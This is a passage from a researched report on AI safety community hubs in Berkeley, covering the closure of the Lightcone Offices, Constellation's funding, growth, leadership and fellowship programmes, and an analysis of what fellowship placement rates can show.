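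One of the people Pace interviewed made a related complaint that it was often hard to tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or was trying to work out "how the system of reward" operated, because the questions were so similar. Pace took this as a bad sign, but it is weak evidence. To work in the field at all, the control engineer from the earlier example would have had to ask which topics the funders liked, whose opinion counted and what a good first project looked like. A careerist would have asked the same questions. The interviewee's difficulty shows that questions are a poor way to tell the two apart, but it doesn't show how many careerists there were.

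Finally, Pace wanted to choose much more carefully who benefited from what he built. He had based many of his invitations on people's good standing in the community, but he had a low opinion of how the community awarded it. He thought anyone in alignment who showed some intelligent thought was soon treated as a great researcher for newcomers to learn from, even though fewer than a dozen people had done really great work.

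The two men had overlapping reasons but reached slightly different conclusions. In the comments, a member of Lightcone's team who appears to be Pace wrote that for most of the office's life, even in its last six months, he had thought it was worth supporting the community and certainly the people in the office. He wanted to move on because he thought the team could do something greater. He believed Habryka wanted to step away from the whole community and ask whether Lightcone was improving the world at all.

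Lightcone probably closed the offices mainly because it feared they might be harmful. Handing them over to someone else would have freed Lightcone to do more important work, but it would not have prevented the harm. According to the announcement, Habryka decided on a clean break instead, and Pace agreed.

### Would stricter admission have been enough?

Several commenters thought Lightcone was giving up too much. The team could choose the office's members, so the office could still be useful even though some people in a large movement were wrong or dishonest. One long comment pointed out that much of Habryka's list had no obvious connection to the office. The commenter did not see, for instance, how providing desks encouraged companies to train models on text from the internet, and had the impression that people at the office thought speeding up AI was bad. Even in a harmful community, some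 projects might do good, and a careful operator could support those.

A member of Lightcone's team replied that the office had been meant to support the EA community, and that Lightcone did not get to decide alone who belonged to that community. He said people he did not much respect could come if they had done the work to be members in good standing. He said he had also chosen to avoid some parts of the movement, and that he often tried to welcome people with few connections, such as the first effective altruist from some country, even when he wasn't excited about them.

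The office was indiscriminate partly by design. Habryka told Filan that they had invited 200 people in the first week to get a critical mass from the start. He trusted the community then, so it made sense to let the community's opinion of people decide who came in. This explains why Lightcone had let in so many people it had doubts about, but not why it couldn't stop. Once he no longer trusted the community, Lightcone could have dropped that rule and kept only the members whose work it admired.

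Lightcone probably decided against removing most of its about 100 members partly because it would have been painful to tell them they were no longer good enough while their friends stayed. Closing the office treated everyone the same. It also let the team start again with a stricter membership rule, as Habryka intended to do at the Inn. He told Filan that he imagined adding roughly one regular member a month there.

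Kave made a more general objection in the September 2023 dialogue, which was mainly about LessWrong. Kave did not think Habryka was empowering people indiscriminately, because he could steer the people he helped through his own writing, his moderation, the features he built and the writers he recruited. Habryka agreed that he had some influence, but doubted that it could stop LessWrong from becoming a source of recruits for AI companies or help anyone notice the next FTX sooner.

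They also drew different lessons from the possibility that the community was harmful. Kave at first thought Habryka meant that he should work on fixing it. Habryka meant that he should probably do less work if most of it ended up strengthening a harmful community. Which of them is right depends on whether one person can change a community faster than his other projects strengthen it. Habryka was pessimistic about that, while kave thought Habryka might lead people in a better direction by building something good.

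### Alienation as a rival explanation

Habryka himself suggested another explanation for his doubts. His social environment was becoming more professional and losing things he had liked. He knew that people in this position tend to cling to old ways that no longer suit their surroundings and invent sophisticated reasons for preferring them, and he thought he was doing some of this. He also felt threatened by the growing belief that only people with advanced machine learning skills could contribute to alignment. He wasn't a researcher in the subject, though he could follow almost any conversation between people who were.

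This explanation fits some of his complaints better than others. One would expect someone who missed his old friends to believe that aggressive EA recruitment had displaced the rationality community in the Bay Area, and that rationalists had been better equipped to think sanely about alignment. His views on RLHF and the founding of AI companies are harder to explain this way. They are claims about investment and history that could be true however he felt about his colleagues.

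Pace similarly listed FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic, CEA and MacAskill's career as a public intellectual among the projects that did not seem to him to be built on values he cared about, such as integrity and truth-seeking. In his view, the projects that were built on these values had closed or lacked support, and his examples were MIRI, CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford.

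One commenter, who had been a philosopher at Oxford in the early days of EA and warned that he was biased, thought this was unfair. CEA and MacAskill had been heavily involved in EA's work on global poverty and farm animals, and donations to one malaria charity had saved many lives. Lightcone's own messages, on the other hand, implied that the main effect of the Bay Area rationalists had been to speed up a technology that Lightcone thought might kill everyone. By that standard, MacAskill had done harm mostly to the extent that he had spread the rationalists' ideas about AI. The commenter also mentioned former employees' complaints about CFAR, and several rationalist groups that had either become cults or had to defend themselves against the charge.

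Others answered that he was misreading Pace, and that FTX and early CEA had been just as bad as anything on the rationalist side. He conceded that he probably shouldn't have ranked the two communities and that he didn't know enough about all the organisations involved. But he was right on his main point that if concern about AI risk has mostly accelerated AI, those who worried about it first, including MIRI, must carry a good share of the blame. Habryka was more consistent about this than Pace's list suggests. He thought that much of his own work might have been bad for the world. His main example was making LessWrong look more respectable, which he feared had narrowed what people felt able to discuss there.

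### What the interviews turned up

The same comment complained that Lightcone had written only about the harm its office might have done. The closest thing to evidence of the office's benefits is Pace's 16 interviews in January, which averaged 45 minutes each. Pace wrote that he learned of a number of positive effects from them and became more hopeful about building something similar in the future, but he didn't list the effects in his announcement.

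The interviews probably couldn't have changed the decision. Pace asked people how the closure would affect them and how Lightcone could make it easier, which suggests he had more or less made up his mind. His interviewees also had some reason to be generous, since he had given them free desks.

Even so, Pace was surprised by benefits he learned about in just 16 conversations, although he had run the office for well over a year and had thought hard about what was wrong with it. He might also have missed some collaborations. Organisers notice a new project when somebody announces it, but they can't easily see that a researcher dropped a bad idea after a chat in the kitchen. One person who had been there during the summer MATS programme commented that being able to talk to so many alignment researchers had made them learn more than three times as fast as before. This is a grateful user's subjective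 estimate, and it compares the office with having no alignment researchers around at all, but Pace could not have seen this kind of benefit from the outside.

Another commenter questioned what the closure would achieve. They believed that the organisations at the office had raised the money for a new one within a few weeks, from the same funders that supported Lightcone, and would carry on much as before. If so, the closure did little to slow down the community that Habryka was worried about, though it did free up his and Pace's time.

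## Constellation: from Redwood Research's office to an independent institute

While Lightcone was closing its rented offices, Constellation, Berkeley's other main AI safety office, was becoming an independent organisation. It began as a side project of Redwood Research, a nonprofit started in 2021 to do applied alignment research. By late 2026, Constellation occupied seven floors in downtown Berkeley and had more than 30 staff.

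### Redwood's office and its first users

Constellation was open by the spring of 2022. Redwood Research was then advertising for operations staff, with a deadline of 13 May, and said that people from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) often worked at the office. Redwood offered catered lunches and dinners, and boasted that the office was thirteen seconds from a regional rail station.

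All three groups had ties to Redwood's leaders. Redwood's board consisted of its chief executive, Nate Thomas, along with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Its chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, had spent two years at MIRI. People filling a new office probably start with those they know, but as a result, Redwood's plan to share knowledge between longtermist organisations began with organisations whose leaders could already call each other. If the office helped, it probably helped their junior staff most, because they had fewer other reasons to meet.

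### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10 million in 2021 and $10 million in 2022. By one outside estimate, Redwood spent about a third of this, or roughly $3.3 million a year, running Constellation for people who did not work at Redwood. That is more than twice Lightcone's running costs of $1.4 million.

The FTX Future Fund also awarded Redwood $6.6 million but never paid it. This left a large gap in Redwood's funding, though it meant Redwood did not have to worry, as Lightcone did, that FTX's creditors would want their money back.

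| Date | From | To | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Redwood | $10 million | Research and the office |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Redwood | $10 million | Research and the office |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Redwood | $6.6 million, never paid | Redwood's work |
| May or June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Constellation, as part of Redwood | $3 million | The office |
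| 2023 | Redwood | Constellation, as a new nonprofit | $4.34 million | Handover of the programme |
| Probably 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Constellation | $3.2 million | General support |
| June 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Constellation | $16.75 million, in two grants | Programmes and running costs |

Open Philanthropy dates the $3 million grant to June 2023, but Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, dates it to May. The $3.2 million came after that grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support*. It probably came in 2024, because Constellation received only about $554,000 in donations in 2023, not counting what Redwood handed over.

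The three grants for Constellation itself total $22.95 million. Redwood's $4.34 million should not be added to that total because it included a grant Redwood was holding for Constellation, probably the $3 million from a few months before.

The purpose of the money also changed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was paying for an office. A year later it gave more than five times as much for research, alignment workshops, residencies and fellowships, and classed these grants as support for growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. Office space had become one part of a larger programme to bring people into the field and support them once there.

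The financial figures below come from Constellation's tax returns, as copied in two databases, Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* for 2023 and Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc* for 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.96 million | $12.6 million |
| Expenses | $2.81 million | – |
| Assets at the end of the year | $4.48 million | $18.3 million |

A third database, Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*, lists the later revenue as $13.1 million, perhaps because it counts receipts before deducting some costs. Both figures are too low for Constellation to have booked all of the $16.75 million as income in 2024.

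Not all of Constellation's $18.3 million in assets is savings. Assets grew by $13.8 million in a year when revenue was about $13 million and Constellation also had to pay for staff, rent and caterers, so some of the growth must have come with matching debts. A long lease is one likely source, because accounting rules treat it as both an asset and an obligation to pay.

About $1.06 million, or 18%, of Constellation's 2023 revenue came from services rather than donations. This was probably mostly what organisations paid for their space. Open Philanthropy had paid Redwood for Open Philanthropy staff to use the office, and a member of the Lightcone Offices had recommended that those offices charge for space too.

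Constellation's annual budget was about $20 million by April 2026, according to its job advertisement *Director of Business Operations* (2026), which names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as the funder. The grants in the table would barely cover one year of that budget, so Coefficient Giving has presumably given much more since June 2024.

Constellation's budget of $20 million a year comes to $80,000 for each of the 250 people in the building on a given day, compared with Lightcone's $14,000 a year per member. Most of the difference may come from other expenses, since Constellation's budget also has to cover events, about 30 employees and programmes for people who are there for only a few months. In the advertisement, Constellation presents its funder as a source of stability and long-term capital. That is true for as long as the funder stays satisfied, but Constellation would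 have great difficulty replacing that much money every year.

### Leaving Redwood

Constellation was still a project of Redwood when Open Philanthropy made its 2023 grant. Later that year, Redwood transferred the whole programme, together with the $4.34 million in restricted money and other assets, to a new nonprofit called Constellation Research Center. The US tax authorities recognised the nonprofit as a charity in January 2024.

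Salaries allow a rough guess at when the new nonprofit started up. It paid Thomas about $99,000 in 2023 and $280,000 in 2024, according to Lucido Data. Its other co-founder, James Bregan, received about $135,000 and then $283,000. If their pay rates stayed the same, Thomas was on the payroll for a little over four months of 2023 and Bregan for nearly six, so Constellation would have begun paying its own staff in the summer of 2023, a few months after the Lightcone Offices closed.

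The tax filing records the handover but no reason for it, though some practical ones are obvious. Redwood was a research group that had ended up running the premises and catering for about 20 organisations, some of which might have disliked depending on another research group for their desks. With Constellation separate, a donor could pay for the office without funding Redwood's research, or the other way round. The new grants for fellowships and workshops would have been a further reason, since Redwood could hardly have managed so large a programme alongside its research.

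Thomas had run Redwood for two years before he became chief executive of Constellation, and he kept a role at Redwood as chair of its board, according to *Nate Thomas*, a short biography from Redwood Research. Cause IQ classes Constellation as a subordinate organisation of Redwood, though this may simply reflect the handover. Redwood's researchers also stayed in the network, so the split at first changed the legal form and management more than the people involved.

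By April 2026 the board was more mixed. Thomas and Bregan held two of the four seats. The other two members were Owain Evans, who runs the research group Truthful AI, and Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI.

In February 2025, California's charity register listed the new organisation as delinquent, which meant it was not supposed to operate or raise money for charitable purposes in the state. Late paperwork is a common cause, and Constellation had filed its first federal tax return only the previous November. It has since changed its name to Constellation Institute, keeping the same tax number, and now describes the research centre in Berkeley as a project of the institute.

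### How large it became

Constellation's job advertisements are the best source on its size, because most open with a short description of the office. They are also the main source of confusion about its size, because some give the number of people who come in each week and others the number who come in each day.

| Date | Space | People a week | People a day | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
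| June 2023 | – | – | – | About 20 |
| About 2024 | – | Over 100 | – | – |
| By April 2025 | Four or five floors | Over 100 | – | Dozens |
| By March 2026 | – | Over 200 | – | Dozens |
| Early 2026 | – | Over 250 | – | – |
| April 2026 | 60,000 square feet | – | 250 | – |
| 2026 | Five floors | – | 200 to 400 | – |
| Autumn 2026 | Seven floors | – | – | More than 25 |

Only the weekly figures, which come from Constellation's job advertisements, can be compared over several years. The first figure appears in *Program Manager* and again in *Site Operations Lead*, which was online by April 2025. It had risen to over 200 in *Director of Site Services* and to over 250 in *Senior Business Operations Generalist*. Weekly use therefore seems to have more than doubled in about a year, though some of the increase may have happened earlier, because an organisation can easily copy a sentence from one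 advertisement to the next without updating the number.

Constellation claimed over 250 people a week in early 2026 and 250 a day in April. This is odd because a weekly count is normally higher than a daily one. If 150 people come every weekday and another 150 come once a week, 300 different people use the office in a week, but only 180 are there on an average day. Both of Constellation's figures could be right if the office was growing quickly or if "over 250" was a cautious minimum. Somebody may also have written "day" and meant "week".

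The highest figure, 200 to 400 people a day, comes from Constellation's job advertisement *Facilities Coordinator / Facilities Specialist*. The person hired would deal with everyone who entered the building, so the range may well include event guests and short-term visitors, whereas the figure of 250 a day is supposed to cover "leading researchers and experts". Neither figure is a count of members with standing access. The network of 600 people that Constellation describes isn't one either, since it also includes policymakers and funders, some of whom probably visit only occasionally.

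Constellation seems to have had four or five floors in early 2025. Its advertisement for a Site Operations Lead lists five on a jobs site but four on Constellation's own website, so the office may have been expanding at the time. By the autumn of 2026, it had seven. The 60,000 square feet Constellation reported in April were already more than four times what Lightcone had rented at its largest.

The number of organisations grew much less. About 20 used the office in 2023, and more than 25 were based there in 2026. These counts are not quite equivalent, since an organisation can use an office without being based in it, and the "dozens" in the advertisements probably include the employers of people who only work there part of the time. Still, most of the growth seems to have come from organisations getting larger and from more fellows and visitors. The source of the growth matters more to a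 newcomer than the number of floors, because a fellowship can bring in someone whom nobody in the building knows, while a growing organisation fills desks with people it has already chosen.

Constellation's own staff grew too. It reported 13 employees in its 2023 filing and had about 30 in April 2026, when it expected to have 40 to 50 within a year. Its programmes team had only three people in January 2025, according to Constellation's *Head of Programs*. By March 2026 the kitchen alone had about eight. Constellation counted meals among its "community programs", alongside the design of the workspace and the office Slack. Shared meals may be one of the most useful things a hub provides if unpublished knowledge spreads mainly through conversation.

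### The four strategies

Constellation now describes its purpose as making sure that people develop, deploy and govern transformative AI safely, and it has four strategies for doing so. Constellation's *Recruiter* ties these strategies to three shortages in AI safety: people, the ability to carry out projects, and cooperation.

- **Mobilization** means finding talented people and placing them in important jobs.
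- **Incubation** means helping founders start new organisations and projects.
- **Growth** means helping existing organisations do more.
- **Convening** means bringing people together so that they can coordinate.

Only convening closely resembles Redwood's original aim of getting longtermist organisations to share knowledge. The description also no longer uses the word "longtermist" and now covers AI safety and security.

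**Mobilization** is partly a recruitment service. Constellation's *Talent Mobilization Lead* describes a job that involves finding people, advising them and introducing them to employers. Some move from a university to applied safety research, others from a fellowship to a leading AI company. The same person helps run research programmes, including the fellowships. Of the four strategies, this one is most obviously meant for newcomers like the control engineer. It could also end up placing people with employers who would have found them anyway.

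Constellation made its **incubation** work more formal in the autumn of 2026, when it invited applications for a Founders Residency. Three to six founding teams will spend six months in the office from January 2027, with up to four people from each team. Constellation doesn't charge them, pay them or take a share of their companies. Each team gets desks and a Constellation staff member who helps with decisions and introductions. There is a review around the fourth month but no curriculum. Most teams then move elsewhere.

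Constellation justifies the residency with an argument from economic geography. Firms in the same industry often gather in one place, as they did in Silicon Valley, because they can find staff and investors more easily there. They also pick up tacit knowledge, which people have from experience but seldom write down. Applying this knowledge-spreading hypothesis to founders is reasonable. But much of what the residency offers is contacts, such as a first engineer or a funder who makes grants of $250,000 or more, and a team could benefit greatly from these without learning anything new about AI safety. Constellation also expects most teams to arrive with some funding.

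**Growth** is harder to assess. Constellation promises strategic and operational help to organisations that want to expand, though some of that help may just be more desks. Its December 2026 staff list names two people on a single team for incubation, growth and mobilization, compared with eight on research programmes and five on convening. Constellation still seems to put far more effort into individual researchers than into building up organisations, since the research programmes do much of the mobilization.

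**Convening** includes a weekly seminar and occasional larger events. In August 2024 Constellation held a workshop on policy for the most advanced AI systems, where participants discussed memos over several days. According to Constellation, a one-day event in November 2025 brought people from industry to hear and question safety researchers. Constellation also runs a programme of briefings for senior decision-makers from outside the field. These events may pass on some knowledge to people who will never have a desk in the office. But a day of talks is unlikely to replace months of conversation, and Constellation itself argues that its advantage over a conference is that people keep seeing each other.

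### Who runs it

In December 2026 Nicole Ross was interim chief executive. She had led the convening team and had earlier worked at GiveWell, CEA and Coefficient Giving, Constellation's main funder. She most likely succeeded Meghna Mann as head of the organisation, although Mann's title was President.

Thomas was the first chief executive after the split. His entry in The Org's staff directory, *Nate Thomas*, lists him as a former chief executive who now advises Constellation. Mann came from outside AI safety. She had run the technology company MetaMap before she joined Constellation as chief operating officer in January 2025, according to The Org's *Meghna Mann*. By April 2026 she was President and came first in the list of leaders. The list had no chief executive, and Ross was still Director of Convening.

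The change therefore came between April and December 2026, by which time Mann no longer appeared among the staff. Constellation calls Ross its interim chief executive but doesn't explain why the post needed filling. The title suggests that the board had not yet made a permanent choice. Alexandra Bates had taken Ross's old job, also on an interim basis, so two of the five members of the leadership team held temporary posts.

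## Who gets into Constellation, and by which routes

Many people who work at Constellation didn't have to apply to it, because an organisation based there hired them and the job included a desk. Everyone else gets in through a membership review, an invitation or one of several programmes. The first programmes were short training courses that Redwood ran before Constellation had its own staff.

### MLAB and REMIX

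MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, was a three-week course in January 2022 that taught programmers the machine learning needed for alignment research. Redwood and Lightcone organised it at Constellation. Applications closed on 15 November 2021, according to *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, so the office was already open that autumn, some months before it appears in Redwood's job notices. The organisers paid all expenses and planned to invite about 20 "technically talented effective altruists", but 28 people took part.

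Redwood's second course, in August 2022, had room for about 40 people. Applicants filled in a form, took online tests and then talked to someone from Redwood. They needed to be strong programmers with about a year of university maths. In *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp*, Redwood said it had turned away many applicants for the first course and would strongly favour people who wanted to work on alignment or other parts of effective altruism.

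Redwood also used the course to recruit, hiring three of the first 28 participants and making an offer to a fourth, who declined. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start a job immediately, which left about nine who could. If all four offers went to people in that group, Redwood made offers to nearly half of the participants who were available.

REMIX followed in the winter of 2022–23. Participants spent at least a month on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Redwood paid them, trained them for a week and then had them do research in small groups. Redwood no longer favoured effective altruists, and it didn't ask for experience in interpretability. It wanted people who knew Python and linear algebra and had done experimental science, so the control engineer from the earlier example would have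 had a fair chance.

Critics of Redwood complained in 2023 that it had brought in 30 to 50 junior people for REMIX with too little mentorship, and that many of their projects had failed in predictable ways. The critics based this on conversations and did not count the failures. Their figure matches the number Redwood had expected to accept, so it may not be the number who came. But the complaint is plausible, because Redwood had no more than about 15 researchers of its own and planned for some participants to arrive early and advise the others. The critics added that Redwood meant to drop REMIX's line of research within about six months.

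Buck Shlegeris had said that the research would probably be worth doing, but that there were strong reasons for doubt. Redwood went ahead partly to train people and to practise running large projects. People can learn a lot even when a project fails. Gabriel Wu, who directed Harvard's AI safety student group, said he had probably never learned as much about any topic as he did in four weeks on a programme at Constellation. He doesn't name the programme, but the length fits REMIX.

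### The open calls of late 2023

In autumn 2023, Constellation invited applications for two new programmes. The Astra Fellowship paired people with an experienced adviser for a research project of about three months. The Visiting Researcher Program, which later became the Visiting Fellowship, was for people who already had their own work. Both had a deadline of 17 November.

Strangers had been able to apply to MLAB and REMIX too, but accepted applicants now worked for months among Constellation's members, and an Astra fellow also had an adviser who might later hire them. An Australian charity, AI Safety Support, gave the first Astra fellows $15,000 each for ten weeks of research, according to Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*.

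Constellation did not open a second round of Astra until August 2025. In the meantime, strangers could apply to be Visiting Fellows, but that was little help to people who didn't yet work in the field. Constellation advertised the second round more widely. USC Viterbi's *[PhD] Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), a notice from a computer science department in Los Angeles, advertised it to doctoral students who might never have read an effective altruist forum.

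### The routes in 2026

| Route | Who decides | Main requirement | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job at a resident organisation | The employer | Whatever the job needs | As long as the job | Salary from the employer |
| Individual membership | Constellation | "Fit" and a theory of change | – | – |
| Hosting and short visits | Constellation | Relevant work | Short or ongoing | Workspace, at one time for a fee |
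| Visiting Fellowship | Constellation | Full-time AI safety work | 3–6 months | Housing, travel and meals |
| Astra Fellowship | Constellation, with tests for particular mentors | Research or strategic ability | 5 months | $8,400 a month; compute for some |
| Generator Residency | Constellation and Kairos | Ability to run projects | 3 months | $6,000 a month, housing and travel |
| Founders Residency, formerly the Incubator | Constellation | A tested plan for an organisation | 6 months | Desks and introductions |

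Employees of resident organisations have the most secure places and are usually the best paid. In 2023, Redwood's critics put the salary of a junior or mid-level research engineer at Redwood at $150,000 to $250,000. Constellation chooses which organisations to host, but those organisations choose their own staff, so Constellation only indirectly influences who gets in this way.

Constellation reviews individual members itself. Its convening team helps to evaluate their applications for "fit and theory of change", according to Constellation's *Program Coordinator (UX)*, an advertisement for an entry-level job on that team. A theory of change is an account of how someone's work would lead to the result they want, in this case safer AI. This seems a better test than the Lightcone Offices' "good standing", because the reviewer has to think about the work and not just who funded it. But "fit"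 is vague, and the best theories of change probably come from people who already know how insiders argue about AI risk.

Constellation says it offers hosting and short visits to "select individuals and teams". According to an older description, it also offered desks for a fee to people whose work suited its mission but none of its programmes. Its convening team also pays for some people to visit.

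### The Visiting Fellowship

Visiting Fellows must already work full time in AI safety or a closely related field. They continue that work at Constellation for three to six months and normally come in at least three days a week. The *Visiting Fellowship* covers housing, travel and meals but not a stipend, although Constellation may arrange a paid residency or help find funding for someone who could not otherwise come. A new group starts each quarter, and nobody can stay for more than six months in any two years.

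The programme is for people who are already in the field but new to the office. *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation*, the call for autumn 2025, describes the ideal candidate as someone who already has funding and either has a mentor or is experienced enough to work mostly alone. The 2024 fellows included Jaime Sevilla, director of the research institute Epoch AI, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who had worked on nuclear and environmental law and came to study how liability and insurance could make AI developers more careful.

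For such people, the fellowship could do a lot to spread unpublished knowledge between Berkeley and other places. It can also lead to a permanent place in Berkeley's network. Alex Mallen visited while working on interpretability at EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community. He later joined Redwood.

### The Astra Fellowship

Astra is the best route for someone like the control engineer. Fellows spend five months on a project with weekly guidance from a mentor, and Constellation pays them $8,400 a month, or $42,000 in total. Those doing empirical research also get about $15,000 a month for computing, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. Fellows in strategy and governance instead get $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences.

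Applicants to the empirical stream go through an initial screening, a coding test with a reference check, further work tests and an interview. The strategy stream has three stages, one of which depends on the mentor. Constellation says applicants need no prior experience in AI safety, but its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists basic knowledge of AI safety and machine learning among the things Constellation looks for. Applicants to the strategy stream should have a "deep familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI", according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*. Someone could gain that familiarity by reading, but it would be easier to gain from the conversations that the fellowship gives access to.

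Both streams also ask for at least two references, and Constellation encourages applicants to include one from its own network if they can. Staff learn more from a referee whose judgement they know, which helps them choose among hundreds of unfamiliar applicants. But this gives an advantage to people who have already met an insider, even in the programme meant to bring in newcomers. Constellation doesn't say how much weight a reference from its network carries.

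Of the fellows' 34 mentors in strategy and governance, 13 worked at Coefficient Giving, Constellation's main funder. Five of the 11 in the empirical stream worked at Redwood. A fellow may therefore spend five months getting to know someone who could later hire them or recommend them for a grant. This helps the fellow, but it also lets the field's central organisations choose which newcomers they get to know.

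### The Generator and Founders Residencies

Constellation started the Generator Residency in June 2026 with Kairos, an organisation that runs AI safety training programmes. It is for generalists, meaning people who manage projects, recruit staff, run events or start organisations. The two organisers argued that research jobs attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often had five or fewer despite hundreds of applications. They counted applicants as qualified only if they already knew a fair amount about AI safety, so some of the shortage came from their own definition. A commenter who worked in think tank operations thought a really good manager could pick up a new field in two or three weeks. An organiser replied that learning the field could take months and often didn't work.

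*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the 27 people accepted from about 1,500 applicants, just under 2%. Several went straight to work for the organisations around them. One became chief of staff to Nicole Ross, who led Constellation's convening team at the time. Another built Talent Commons, a directory that lets AI safety organisations share data on applicants and participants, with their consent. If it works, programmes will more easily find newcomers who narrowly missed a place on another one. It could also spread one programme's poor judgement of a person to several others.

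The competition left some people bitter. In May 2026, a panel that included the residency's manager discussed how generalists could enter the field. The notice for the event, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, describes the way in as "largely informal" and says that people often get in through referrals. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* recounts that some of those attending had just failed to get into Generator and asked how a field could be so short of people and yet so selective. The panelists mostly advised them on how to stand out. That couldn't have helped most of them, because better applications wouldn't have increased the number of places beyond 27.

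Constellation seems to take some care over the applicants it turns down. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from more than 20 programmes and praises Constellation's for explaining what it looks for and what earlier applicants did that stood out.

The Founders Residency, which replaced the Incubator, is for people later in their careers. Founders must have tested their idea with people who know the area, often in another programme or fellowship. Constellation directs people who are still exploring ideas to Astra. Applicants to the residency provide references, and strong ones have one or two conversations with the programme lead. The residency lasts six months, after which some teams may keep a connection to the office. Someone could join Astra with no ties to Constellation, return as a founder and stay on as an affiliate, but would have to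 pass a new selection each time.

### Fellows from Anthropic and OpenAI

Constellation also helps run fellowships for the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) offered its first safety fellows a workspace at Constellation from September 2026 to February 2027, though they could also work remotely. The dates were almost the same as those of that year's Astra Fellowship. The OpenAI fellows get a stipend, mentors and computing support, but no access to the company's internal systems. Applicants sent questions to an address at Constellation.

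Anthropic's fellows spend four months on research close to the company's priorities. According to Anthropic, they don't need a background in AI safety and can work from Berkeley or London. Anthropic reported in a later advertisement that more than 80% of the first cohort produced papers and over 40% joined the company full time.

So AI companies have chosen some of the people at Constellation and may soon employ them. This could be very useful to the other fellows, who can learn how safety research works inside a company and get to know people there. But it could also make Constellation a source of recruits for AI companies, as Habryka feared LessWrong would become. Whether this is harmful depends on whether hiring such people makes those companies safer, or mainly more capable and more respectable.

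### What the 80% figure can show

Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, at organisations such as Redwood, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* (2025) says instead that over 80% had moved into full-time jobs at top AI safety organisations, which could include people who have since left those jobs. Constellation doesn't give the size of the cohort or explain how it followed people up.

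The figure is also similar to that of other fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 participants and alumni of nine other fellowships and finds, in preliminary results, that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. More than 10% of the fellows went on to do another fellowship. Astra may be no better than its rivals at getting people into jobs, or much of the record of all these programmes may come from selecting people who were already likely to work in the field.

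The percentage cannot settle this. Suppose a fellowship takes 40 people, and a year later 32 of them (80%) have full-time safety jobs. At Astra's current rate, the 40 stipends would cost $1.68 million.

| Invented case | Would have had safety jobs anyway | Have them after the fellowship | Extra people | Stipends per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fellowship does most of the work | 12 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 20 | $84,000 |
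| Selection does most of the work | 30 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 2 | $840,000 |

The fellowship would advertise the same 80% in both cases, although it achieves ten times as much in the first. Comparing fellows with near-misses, the applicants who came closest to getting in, could help distinguish the two cases. Suppose 28 of the 40 nearest misses, or 70%, also have safety jobs. This suggests that the fellowship raised the chance of getting one by about 10 percentage points, which is four extra people. If the near-misses were less able or less determined than the fellows, the true effect is smaller. If many of them went to MATS instead, the comparison shows only how much more this fellowship helps people than MATS would have.

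Even this comparison would be imprecise. With 40 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/40 + 0.7 × 0.3/40), or nearly 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for a 10-point difference therefore runs from about −9 to +29 points, so the fellowship might have had no effect. Constellation would probably need to combine several cohorts or pool its data with other programmes. By September 2026, none of 17 AI safety talent programmes, including Astra, had published such a comparison, although they turn away many applicants and could look up what most of those applicants did next.

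A fellowship's value may come mainly from two or three exceptional people, whom a comparison of applicants around the cutoff leaves out. But exceptional people are also the most likely to have found a job without help, and getting someone into a job adds little if the employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good.

### What former fellows and members say

The accounts Constellation publishes are more specific than its percentage, but Constellation chose them, and they come from people who got in and were happy there. Lionel Levine, a professor of mathematics at Cornell, wrote that he had always wanted to belong to a team of very clever people doing meaningful work, and that Constellation was the only place that had felt like one. He praises the people warmly but doesn't mention anything he learned.

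Martín Soto, who later joined the UK AI Security Institute, comes closer to describing how knowledge spreads. He valued "endless conversations" with his mentor and everyone else in the building, on subjects from theoretical alignment to governance. Aryan Bhatt learned a lot about doing good research from his mentor, Shlegeris, and now runs a team at Redwood and mentors Astra fellows himself. Michael Chen worked with the evaluation group METR during the fellowship and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Bhatt and Chen both went to work for the organisation they were paired with, so Astra was also a long job trial for them.

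People whom Constellation did not choose describe entering the field less cheerfully. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* draws on accounts from 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and policy, who called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. Their accounts were not about Constellation in particular, and people who found the change easy may have had less reason to talk about it.

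Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean give the strongest of the published accounts. They first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, where they began the scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how advanced AI might develop. They also co-founded the AI Futures Project. They don't say whether they already knew Kokotajlo or would have worked with him without the programme.

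## The 2023 complaints about Constellation's culture and funder ties

At the end of March 2023, about a week after the Lightcone Offices closed, an anonymous group calling itself Omega published a long critique of Redwood Research, which still ran Constellation. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) is mostly about Redwood's research and management, including the trouble with REMIX, but a few paragraphs are about the office. According to the critique, people there felt pressure to conform, some felt seen more as possible romantic partners than as colleagues, and Redwood's main funder was too close to Redwood.

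### Who wrote it and whom they asked

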